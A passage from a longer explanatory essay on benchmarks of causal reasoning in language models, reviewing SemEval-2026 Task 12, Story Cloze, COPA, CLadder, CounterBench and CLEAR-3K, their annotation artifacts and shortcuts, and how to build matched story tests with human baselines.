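Unlike the crime in a detective story, a real event has no author who decides its cause. SemEval is an annual workshop where research teams compete on shared tests of language understanding. In Task 12 of the 2026 workshop, systems received about 20 documents on a news topic and had to choose the direct causes of an event from four options. The best system scored 0.95 out of 1, but the winning team halved the points it lost by applying rules about how the questions were built. The people who labelled the causes also often disagreed.

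### Triggers and background conditions

Readers can expect most events in a story to matter because the storyteller chose which ones to mention, but they cannot expect this of news coverage. In *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the documents on each topic come in no particular order and include irrelevant ones that the organisers added on purpose. Each topic's documents total about 28,000 tokens on average, and the longest set has more than 91,000.

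News reports also mention different kinds of causes. A report on a flood may list both prolonged heavy rain and a warming climate. Cao and colleagues want systems to choose the rain, because it triggered the flood, and to treat the warming as a background condition. The necessity test can't distinguish the two if both were necessary for the flood.

Their formal definition doesn't separate them either. It says that a hypothesis $h$ explains an observed event $O$ if $h$ and the background knowledge $K$ together entail $O$:

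$$K \cup \{h\} \models O$$

A system should then pick the simplest and most direct such hypothesis, but the formula doesn't define "direct". The formula also depends on what $K$ contains. If $K$ includes the rain and the fact that such rain causes floods, the flood follows no matter what $h$ is.

### From news reports to questions

Cao and colleagues built the questions in six steps:

1. They collected news reports from 2016 to 2025 on 60 topics.
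2. GPT-4.1 extracted events from the reports, and people removed the badly formed ones.
3. GPT-4.5 merged different descriptions of the same event and arranged the events in timelines, which people checked.
4. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored every earlier event from 0 to 100 as a possible cause of the target event. The researchers used the variance of the three scores to identify uncertain pairs.
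5. Three people labelled each remaining pair of events as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. The researchers kept the majority label and discarded pairs that received three different labels.
6. They combined the causes with distractors to make questions with four options.

The distractors are events that happened after the target event, events that share names or keywords with it but didn't cause it, and indirect causes and background conditions. The researchers took the indirect causes and background conditions from events with low scores in step 4. Some questions also have the option "None of the others are correct causes."

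This produced 2,831 questions: 1,819 for training systems, 400 for development and 612 for the final test. In the training and development sets, 44% of the questions have more than one right answer.

### How the scoring rewards caution

One question concerns the Chinese government's criticism of Japan's plan to release wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, the winning team's paper, give its options in shortened form:

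- A: The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that the release would have a negligible radiological effect.
- B: Japan's cabinet approved a plan for the treated water in 2021.
- C: Japan announced its plan to release the water into the sea.
- D: The plant's operator has used water to cool the fuel rods since 2011.

The right answers are B and C. Without D there would have been little wastewater to argue about, but the answer key excludes D as too remote a cause.

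| Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | correct but incomplete |
| B and C | 1 | complete |
| B, C and D | 0 | includes a wrong option |

Suppose a system gives B a probability of 1 of being correct, A and D a probability of 0, and C a probability of $p$. Answering B alone scores 0.5 if C is correct and 1 if it isn't, so the expected score is $1 - p/2$. Answering B and C has an expected score of $p$, so adding C raises the expected score only if $p$ is above 2/3.

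A system can also score well without ever finding a second cause. Karafyllis and colleagues report that only 18.3% of the test questions have more than one right answer. A system that always gave exactly one correct option would score 0.5 on those questions and 1 on the other 81.7%, for an average of 0.91. That would tie for second place on the leaderboard.

### Full documents and summaries

Before the competition, Cao and colleagues gave 200 questions to three models, with either the full documents or a summary by Gemini 2.0.

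| Model | Full documents | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.66 | 70.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.65 | 60.72 |
| GLM-4 | 58.12 | 60.36 |

All three models did better with the summary, though only Qwen's gain is large for a sample of this size. The pilot results are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard, because official scores on 200 questions would move in steps of 0.25 points and so couldn't produce these figures in a single run. SemEval's *Abductive Event Reasoning*, the task's home page, cites pilot experiments as evidence that even state-of-the-art models struggle, but these three models date from 2023 and 2024.

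Cao and colleagues conclude that finding the right evidence is the main constraint on performance. This may be true only of weaker models. When Karafyllis and colleagues filtered out about 27% of the documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on 100 questions, but GPT-5.2's rose only from 0.810 to 0.818 on the development set. Irrelevant text may affect strong models less, or they may have already learned the causes of these events in training. Scores from models given no documents would help show which explanation is right, but neither team reports any.

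### What the best systems did

The competition had 122 registered participants, and the final leaderboard lists 19 systems. These are some of them:

| Team | Score | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.95 | prompted reasoning model, document filtering, consistency rules |
| d-itlab | 0.91 | separate checks of each option, surprisal, trained classifier |
| HCMUS_RepeatedGames | 0.90 | document search, 32-billion-parameter model trained on the task |
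| KDW | 0.88 | small model trained on a larger model's reasoning |
| CausalMinds | 0.88 | GPT-4.1-mini trained on questions with shuffled options |
| uir-cis | 0.80 | trained Qwen2.5 32B, chain of thought, majority vote |
| sutta | 0.76 | Qwen3-8B without extra training, several prompted roles, majority vote |
| YNU-HPCC | 0.73 | small classifier trained partly on a larger model's answers |

The winning team's consistency rules require neither the documents nor any knowledge of causes. About 23% of the training and development questions contain the same option twice, so one rule gives identical options the same verdict. Another prevents a system from choosing "none of the others" together with a cause. Further rules apply verdicts from one question to others about the same target event. The rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score from 0.904 to 0.952. Without them, it would have scored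 slightly below the second-placed team, Terao and Tachioka (2026). Their system, described in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, judged each option in several stages and used the surprisal of the candidate sentences as further evidence.

The "none" option may offer an even easier shortcut. According to SemEval's description of the data, every question has this option, but Karafyllis and colleagues found it in only 324 of the 2,219 training and development questions. Their table of answers also lists "none" as the answer to 324 questions. If both counts are right, the option is correct whenever it appears.

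Scores on the development set can mislead too. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Sun, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a score of 0.97 on that set but 0.73 on the test set. Judging by the numbers of topics and documents, the training and development questions share 36 topics, while the test covers 24 new ones, so the classifier had probably learned about particular events. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not trained on the task, did better on the test set than on the development set.

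### Step-by-step reasoning

Karafyllis and colleagues tested three models with and without longer reasoning, and all three scored higher with it. On the development set, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.781 to 0.794, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.790 to 0.828, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 0.709 to 0.774. The prompt required every model to write a sentence or two about each option before answering, so this compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is small enough to be due to chance.

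Other teams used written reasoning in different ways. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, took a majority vote over nine chains of thought. Zou, Yang and Zeng (2026), in *sutta at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, prompted one small model to reason in several roles. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, trained a small model on a larger one's reasoning to reduce the cost. Since these systems differ in many other ways, their ranks don't show which use of reasoning works best. Cao and colleagues add that some teams got worse results with a chain of thought or several rounds of prompting. CausalMinds reported that simply training GPT-4.1-mini on the questions worked better than more complicated prompting.

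### Ghani's flight or the American withdrawal?

Karafyllis and colleagues examined the errors of 14 models on the development set. The models left out correct causes 1,389 times and chose too many only 52 times. GPT-5.2 perfectly answered 91% of the questions with one right answer, but only 53% of those with several. The uir-cis team's Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, tended to choose too many options.

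One question is why Taliban fighters spread across the streets of Kabul. Twelve of the 14 models chose President Ashraf Ghani fleeing the country, but the correct answer in the key is the start of the American withdrawal in early July. Karafyllis and colleagues call this a bias towards the nearest cause. But Cao and colleagues designed the task to favour triggers over background conditions, and by that standard Ghani fleeing is at least as good an answer.

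The prompt may also have encouraged such answers. Under its instructions, the models had to avoid chains of several steps and choose only causes that could realistically produce the event by themselves. This rules out enabling conditions, which aren't sufficient on their own. Karafyllis and colleagues later wrote a prompt to check whether the event could have happened without the cause, but they report no scores for it.

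### What an agreement of 0.51 means

The three annotators had trouble with the same distinction. Cao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' alpha was 0.51, so they disagreed about half as much as expected by chance. If the three labels were equally common and all disagreements counted the same, two annotators would have given different labels to about a third of the pairs.

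The disagreement matters more if annotators differed over whether there was a direct cause at all ("none" versus "moderate") than if they differed only over its strength ("moderate" versus "strong"). Cao and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of disagreement, or say whether a moderate cause counts as a right answer. They keep only majority labels, though, which should be more reliable than one person's.

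Some published answers remain doubtful. One question is why Facebook changed its name to Meta at its annual Connect event, and one cause labeled correct is that Mark Zuckerberg introduced Meta at that event. This seems to describe the same event in other words.

A system can score 0.95 despite such disagreement partly because many distractors are easy to reject. For one question about Ontario's tax on electricity exports in response to Donald Trump's tariffs, the wrong options include the shooting of President McKinley in 1901. A system can reject that option without any fine judgement about what makes a cause direct.

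### Do the questions favour models?

Models shaped the questions at almost every stage, which could make the test easier for similar models. If the researchers dropped the pairs on which the three scoring models disagreed, as their description suggests, they removed some of the cases that models find hardest. They also used the models' low scores to choose background distractors, and a newer model that scores events similarly would tend to reject the same ones.

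The best results came from newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the same three families that scored the pairs. But these are also among the strongest models overall, so the ranking alone doesn't show favouritism. The human labels also evidently changed some verdicts, since none of the 14 models gave a fully correct answer to 42 of the 400 development questions. A fairer check would compare model families on questions that people wrote and labelled without help from a model.

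No human baseline exists for the questions. The annotators labelled pairs of events, and their majority labels became the answer key, so their agreement can't serve as a human score. Testing new readers would be practical because the 612 test questions cover only 24 topics, so someone who spent an hour or two reading one topic's documents could answer about 25 questions.

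## Causal tests that can be passed without causal reasoning

Some of the best-known tests of causal reasoning have the same weakness as the news task, whose winners gained points from how the questions were built. In Story Cloze, a program can often pick the right one of two endings without seeing the story. The same is true of COPA's answer options, though to a lesser degree. On CLadder, a test of formal causal inference, a simple classifier scores 87% using surface features such as which of two numbers is larger. This doesn't prove that language models take the same shortcuts, and some results on CLadder suggest that the best models do more.

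### Story endings that give themselves away

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. In one story, Karen's college roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. In the right ending they become good friends, and in the wrong one Karen hates her roommate.

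Online workers wrote both endings. Each ending had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Three other workers then rated the completed stories, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 of 13,500 cases with unanimous ratings. The human score of 100% is therefore partly a result of this filtering. The best program the researchers tried got 58.5%, while always choosing the first ending would get 51.3%. The researchers concluded that any model that did well would be showing some deeper understanding of stories.

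A year later, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) reported 72.4% accuracy for a simple classifier that was not given the first four sentences. It used the length of each ending, short strings of letters, and short sequences of words in which grammatical labels replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A neural language model given the whole story reached 67.7%.

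The classifier worked because people write differently when they have to write a wrong ending. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used negative words such as "hates", while right endings had more pronouns and more uses of "and". In one story, John acts silly to attract a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected." The "and" in the first ending and the name at the start of the second are enough to choose correctly. A person could also reject the wrong ending without reading the story, using only the knowledge that few people enjoy rejection.

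Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) produced a repaired version of the test in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. Workers took complete five-sentence stories and changed the last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense on its own, differ in length from the original by no more than three words, and do more than add a "not".

| System | Original test | Repaired test |
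|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best published system, which also reads the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Program that picks the ending with words most similar to the story's | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The best system fell below the classifier that ignores the story, so much of its original score probably came from the endings. The repair removed only about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The repair also seems to have made another shortcut more useful, since the word-similarity program improved by more than five points. Perhaps workers often made an ending wrong by replacing a word that suited the story with one that didn't.

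### Telltale words in COPA

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is a set of 1,000 questions that Melissa Roemmele and colleagues published in 2011. Each question describes an event and gives two possible causes or effects, and the task is to choose the more plausible one. For example, the two possible causes of a man breaking his toe are that he got a hole in his sock and that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The question writers had instructions to be brief and avoid names and slang, which may be why Schwartz and colleagues' classifier got only 53.2% on COPA.

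Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, still found clues to the right answer in the wording of the options. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following his handler's unintended cues.) They trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on the two options without the event, and it got 59.6% of the test questions right. They traced this to common words that appear unevenly in right and wrong options. In 85 of the 500 training questions, only one option contains "the", and that option is right 39% of the time. With only 85 questions, that difference could be due to chance, but RoBERTa's score on 500 separate test questions is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

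To balance the words, Kavumba and colleagues gave every training question a twin with the same options and a new event:

| Event | "She was in a good mood" | "She was nervous" |
|---|---|---|
| The woman hummed to herself. | right | wrong |
| The woman trembled. | wrong | right |

In the original training questions, an option containing the word "a" is right slightly more often than not. In this pair, choosing the option with "a" gets the humming question right and the trembling question wrong. Any rule that uses only the options must pick the same one both times, so it scores exactly 50% on the pair.

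The researchers then trained RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, on the original or the balanced questions, and tested them on the unchanged COPA test set. They called a test question easy if the options-only model got it right in all three of its training runs.

| Training questions | BERT, easy | BERT, hard | RoBERTa, easy | RoBERTa, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (500) | 83.9% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
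| Balanced (500) | 76.8% | 72.8% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Balanced (1,000) | 74.7% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Balanced training largely removed BERT's advantage on the easy questions without lowering its accuracy on the hard ones. BERT had been using the giveaways but could do most of the task without them. With the same amount of training data, balancing made almost no difference on the hard questions, so the later gains on them may come from training on twice as many examples.

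Mirroring can't remove associations between the event and the right option, such as the one between "trembled" and "nervous". Several early programs that relied on how often words occur together scored 65% to 71% on COPA. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) shuffled the words within each option, and RoBERTa still got 78%. The paper treats this as evidence of superficial cues, but a person who saw "foot hammer his on dropped he a" could also guess how the man broke his toe. The result shows that COPA rarely depends on word order, but the model may still have learned that a dropped hammer can break a toe.

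### Questions that a model may have seen

The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, think this is likely for COPA. They wrote new questions, called CausalProbe-2024, from news published after the training cutoffs of four models. All four, including Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Opus, scored lower on these than on COPA and other earlier tests. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder version of CausalProbe-2024.

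Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how recent the news is and conclude that models mostly retrieve learned causal knowledge. But the harder version also includes false causal relations meant to mislead, which could also explain the drop. Testing models on equally hard questions about older news would help separate the two explanations.

### CLadder and the two-probability rule

A program can generate new test questions on demand, which prevents models from memorising the answers. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released one such program, CLadder, in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question combines a causal graph, a query, a yes-or-no answer computed from both, and a template that puts the question into words. The queries are about associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). The thesis *Causality for Natural Language Processing*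 (2025) describes a set of 10,000 questions and calls the task highly challenging for language models.

Here is an invented question of this kind. A goat's owner may be careful or careless, which affects both whether the goat wears a bell and whether it gets home after straying. Goats without bells get home 25% of the time, and goats with bells 55% of the time. Does putting a bell on a goat increase its chance of getting home?

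The two-probability rule is to compare the two numbers and check whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". The second number is higher and the word is "increase", so the rule gives "yes". To see how the rule can go wrong, suppose half the goats have careful owners, and 90% of these goats wear bells, compared with 10% of the others.

| Chance of getting home | Without a bell | With a bell |
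|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | 70% | 60% |
| Careless owner | 20% | 10% |
| All goats, as observed | 25% | 55% |
| All goats, if someone decided for every goat | 45% | 35% |

The last row answers the causal question. It weights each kind of owner, $z$, by how common it is among all goats:

$$P(\text{home} \mid do(\text{bell})) = \sum_z P(\text{home} \mid \text{bell}, z)\,P(z) = 0.60 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

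The term $do(\text{bell})$ means putting a bell on every goat, whoever owns it. The same calculation without bells gives 0.45, so the bell lowers the chance by ten points. Goats with bells do better in the observed figures only because most of them have careful owners.

The rule rarely fails in this way on CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows that two numbers are enough to separate the "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly for two of CLadder's ten question types, which concern the average effect of a treatment and its effect on those who received it. Some of the questions contain as many as seven numbers, but the rule needs only the first two.

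If nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome, comparing the two numbers is also the correct causal method, so a right answer doesn't show whether a model used the graph to check that the comparison was fair.

### A classifier that scores 87%

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on surface features of the text. These included the question's length, its first two probabilities and its last one, and whether it contained words or phrases such as "increase" and "more likely". On questions it had not been trained on, the random forest scored 87%, about as well as many current language models.

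The table compares it with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, with reasoning off and at a medium setting.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

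The perfect score on collider bias exposes a flaw in the generator. These questions ask whether one thing affects another when both only contribute to the same outcome. Whatever numbers the question contains, the answer is "no" if it asks whether there is an effect and "yes" if it asks whether there is none.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that formal causal reasoning needs. When they removed the background conditions, the description of the causal graph, or both, the overall accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

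In another test, the researchers removed one token at a time. When they took "hard" out of "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong over 100 runs. They seem to have run this test with GPT-5.2 answering without reasoning. It got 74.9% of such questions right without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the fragility may mainly affect answers given without reasoning.

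### Did the models learn these shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for high scores is that models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the patterns of the program that generated them. This is plausible because the questions have been public since 2023 and many websites carry copies. Training can also raise scores substantially: four open models that had scored 52% to 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. Newer models tend to score higher too, but they are also better at most other tasks. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm the explanation.

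GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the new questions and 94.1% to 95.2% on the published ones, so its score doesn't seem to depend on remembering particular questions. But this comparison can't show whether the model reasons about causes, because a model that had only learned the generator's patterns would also do equally well on both sets.

The deletion tests show that models can score well without the deleted information, but not that they ignore it when they have it. Without the graph, a model can reasonably assume that the two numbers are comparable, which usually gives the right answer in CLadder. If the numbers are missing, it can still guess from the phrasing or from stored knowledge about the subject.

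Some rows of the table are hard to explain by the shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues identified. On effects on those treated, GPT-5.5 scored 88.6% even with reasoning, while the random forest scored 99%. If GPT-5.5 had simply learned to compare two numbers, it should have scored close to the forest. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would follow from fixed rules if an event had been different, the forest did no better than guessing, while reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 70% to 94%. This rise suggests that GPT-5.5 works out many of these answers step by step, because it should have needed reasoning less if it had learned subtler patterns.

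### Near chance on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues' last argument is that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to CounterBench, a similar test by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*. It has 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with nonsense names, so that stored knowledge can't help. One question gives these rules:

- Splee, Blen and Druk all occur if Nuv does, and not otherwise.
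- Plog occurs if Druk doesn't, and it brings about Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough to produce Zimb.
- Zimb leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox.

The answer to "Does Wrox still happen if Nuv and Splee don't?" is "yes". Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, and Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow. A hasty reader might say "no" because removing a cause often removes its effects.

The commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may explain some of these scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o got 52.8% with a standard prompt, 75.8% when the prompt guided it through written steps, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure and worked examples. Two doctoral students got 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, but they had guidelines and practice questions and took four hours.

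GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance with reasoning on, at 50.3% and 52.1%. The one-word format shouldn't explain this, because a reasoning model can work through the steps before it answers. It would be strange if these models couldn't follow rules that GPT-4o can follow with guidance, so a problem with the prompt or the scoring seems more likely. The models' full responses would help show which.

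Other results from the same comparison weaken the case that commercial models were exposed to CLadder questions in training. The four open models' scores on CounterBench rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72% after Clarke and colleagues trained them on CLadder. If commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder questions, they should have improved too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the same features.

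The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, higher than any language model in that comparison. CounterBench therefore has surface patterns of its own, and a high score on it wouldn't prove causal reasoning either. The forest's success is also puzzling, because it did no better than guessing on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are the closest match to CounterBench's questions.

### Mistaking similar meaning for an explanation

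*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tests whether models can tell when one statement explains another and when the two are only closely related in meaning. It uses 3,008 school questions that pair an assertion with a reason. In one, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement, and the reason is that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

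The researchers tested 21 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. When both statements in a pair were true, the highest correlation between any model's verdicts and the answer key was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Larger models tended to accept too many explanations. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 85% of the real explanations but rejected only 64% of the false ones, while the smallest Llama model recognised 12% of the real ones and rejected 87% of the false ones.

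Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on how similar in meaning a reason is to the assertion, but their evidence is thin. When Phi-4 14B wrongly accepted a reason, its similarity to the assertion averaged 0.571, compared with 0.547 when the model rightly rejected it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Real explanations are also slightly more similar to their assertions than false ones are, so similarity is a weak clue to whether an explanation is real.

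The argument's causal conclusion also rests on a correlation. Pairs with similar meanings may be harder to judge because of some other factor, such as both statements concerning the same biological process. A stronger test would be to reword a reason so that it is more similar to the assertion but still explains the same thing, then check whether the model becomes more likely to accept it.

### What carries over to stories

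Researchers can test whether a multiple-choice question about a story can be answered without the story by giving a model only the options. For *The Death Car*, this would show how much of GPT-4's perfect score on the officer's warning came from implausible wrong options. When different people or programs write the right and wrong versions, a model could also tell them apart by writing style. This is a risk with the plot holes that GPT-4 inserted into old tales.

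Mirrored questions carry over too. The versions of Anne's cake story already use the same principle, since they share the sentence about sprinkles.

The two-probability rule has no direct equivalent in a story without numbers. But a program that turns causal graphs into stories can leave other patterns in the text, such as the fixed order of events in Yamin and colleagues' forward stories.

Deletion tests need more care with stories than with CLadder. Nobody can calculate the answer to a CLadder question without its numbers, but a reader can reasonably assume that Anne had decorations even if her story doesn't mention them. A model that makes the same assumption is using a script as people do. The mystery of the silver cup is better suited to a deletion test. Without the clean floor, nothing in the story singles out Ruth, so a model that still accused her would be relying on something other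 than the evidence.

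## How to build a test of causal reasoning in stories

A good test of causal reasoning uses new stories in matched versions, and people and language models answer the same questions about them under the same conditions. It needs many different stories, because adding a story provides much more information than adding questions about the same story or running the same model again. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether models should give the correct answer or the answer people give, since the two can differ.

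### Choosing the kind of inference

A single score for causal reasoning can hide large differences, because a model may explain characters' motives well but predict consequences badly. Researchers should decide whether to test reasoning about what led to an event or what follows from it, and whether to test causes the story states or causes readers must infer. A question about a consequence must concern something the story hasn't yet reported, unlike the "why" questions in the suspense-story study.

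Existing tests leave much of this uncovered. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) listed 50 tasks involved in understanding a narrative and looked for benchmarks (ready-made tests for comparing models) that cover them. Only 39 of the 78 candidates they found had available data, and they estimate that these 39 cover about 27% of the tasks. Four of the benchmarks deal with characters' motives, but none tests identifying what caused an event or noticing that a writer is holding back a cause to make readers curious.

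Some researchers have tested causal reasoning about stories, but Hamilton and colleagues counted only tests that come with public data and code for running them on any model. That excludes most psychological experiments and many annotated story collections. Researchers who want to measure how well a new model explains events in a story still have no standard test to use.

### Writing new stories in matched versions

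The versions of a story should share the sentence that the questions are about and differ only in the earlier text that matters. They should also use similar words, unlike the versions of Anne's cake story, only two of which mentioned decorations.

A test can separate use of what a story states from reliance on stored knowledge by having a cause raise an outcome in one version and lower it in another. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used materials in which some students learned that high urbanisation causes high socioeconomic mobility and others learned that it causes low mobility. Anyone who ignored the instructions and relied on a fixed belief would be wrong in one of the two versions.

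The stories should be new and stay unpublished as far as possible. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends that test makers disclose how they designed a test and whether they checked for its questions in training data, without necessarily releasing the questions in current use. But keeping stories private prevents outsiders from spotting bad ones. One compromise is to publish a few sample stories at the start and the rest once a new set has replaced them.

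### Establishing the causes

Researchers can establish the causes in a story by having experts draw a causal graph, asking ordinary readers why things happened, or specifying the graph before anyone writes the story.

Experts apply the necessity test to pairs of events, as in Marta's story. This produces a full graph, including links that no question covers, and two judges can work separately to measure how far they agree. The method is slow because a story with ten events has 45 pairs, and it works best for causes that the text mentions.

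Ordinary readers are better at supplying unstated causes. For *TellMeWhy* (2021), Lal, Mooney and colleagues used a program to turn actions in 9,636 short stories into 30,519 why-questions, and three people answered each question in their own words. In one story, Rudy is convinced that all bottled water tastes the same, so he buys several brands and tries them. He evidently wanted to do a taste test, but the story never mentions one. For 29% of the questions, at least two of the three people couldn't find the answer in the text. For questions about a story's first action, the share was 55%, since nothing comes before it.

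Lal and colleagues had new people rate the answers to 464 of the questions, and a majority judged 95% of the answers valid. But valid answers can be incomplete. People usually name the cause that seems most interesting, so a cause missing from three answers may still be real. Some answers also treat a later event as the motive for an earlier action. Sandra, who works at a zoo, goes to see the polar bears during her lunch break and ends up taking pictures. The published answer is that she went because she wanted pictures, but she may have gone because she loves seeing the animals, which the story mentions.

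If the graph is made before the story, the writer knows the intended causes, and a program can produce thousands of stories. However, the text may not match the graph, as in the web-based chain that joined a bankruptcy to an unrelated bully's anger. Yamin and colleagues checked for mismatches by having students reconstruct the chains from the stories, and any test built this way needs a similar check.

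The three methods work well together. A writer can start from a small graph, and two judges who haven't seen it can apply the necessity test to the finished story. Asking about 20 readers open why-questions may then reveal causes that the writer and judges missed. If the results conflict, the writer should revise the story. Dropping every story that people disagree about would be a mistake, because it would leave only the easy ones and push the human score towards 100%, as happened with Story Cloze.

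### Collecting human answers

The human baseline needs as much care as the stories. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human and model tests. Reports on story tests should also include the readers' first language and how long they took.

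Dettki and colleagues describe several differences between how the students and the models in their comparison were tested. The 48 students, whose answers came from an earlier experiment, studied the causal relations and took a test on them first. They could see a diagram while answering, and they gave each probability on a slider that started at 50. The models got all the information in one prompt and wrote a number. The students' average answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. The slider may have kept the students' answers closer to the middle.

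People and models should get the same wording, including the same instruction about whether they may use general knowledge. A model has the story in its context while it answers, so people should be able to reread the story unless the test is about memory. Both should get the questions one at a time, in the same order, and neither should be able to change earlier answers, because a later question could give away the answer to an earlier one.

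Fluent adults are the natural baseline for a test in their own language. People still learning the language are worth testing too, but they should be scored separately because their mistakes may come from vocabulary. A generous time limit keeps reading speed from affecting the result. Each person should read only one version of a story, since someone who has read the cause can't forget it when reading the version that leaves it out. For the same reason, a model should get each version in a new conversation.

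### The correct answer or the human one?

The experiment by Dettki and colleagues shows why researchers need to choose a target. Their task described two causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. Other versions used economics or the weather. Students and four models judged how likely one of the causes or the effect was, given information about the others.

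Suppose that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each occur independently in half of all societies, that either one always produces high mobility, and that nothing else does. If a society has high mobility, the probability that it is highly urbanised is 2/3. This falls to 1/2 if interest in religion is also low, because that already explains the mobility. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away". If interest in religion is normal, the probability rises to 1, because urbanisation is then the only possible cause.

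The students' answers moved in the right direction, but only slightly. The students also judged one cause more likely when the other was present, even when they didn't know whether mobility was high. This is a mistake because the task treats the two causes as independent. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't make this mistake.

The researchers then fitted a causal network to each set of answers. The table shows how closely the answers followed the fitted network and how closely the models' answers followed the students'. Both columns are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

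| Reader or model | Match with a causal network | Match with the students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Students | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o followed a causal network more consistently than the students did, and it ties for first place if the aim is sound causal reasoning. It ranks third for predicting what people will think, because its answers were less like the students' than Gemini's or Claude's were.

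The first column measures consistency more than correctness, because each set of answers had its own fitted network. The task gives no base rates, so it has no single correct probability. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with the same students in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*. They found that most models kept more strictly to the stated causes than the students, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes.

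Allowing for other causes can make weak explaining away reasonable. Suppose some unmentioned cause produces high mobility in half the societies that have neither stated cause. In a high-mobility society, the probability of high urbanisation is then 2/3 instead of 1 if interest in religion is normal, and still 1/2 if interest is low. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 17. The prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so people and models may have been solving slightly different problems.

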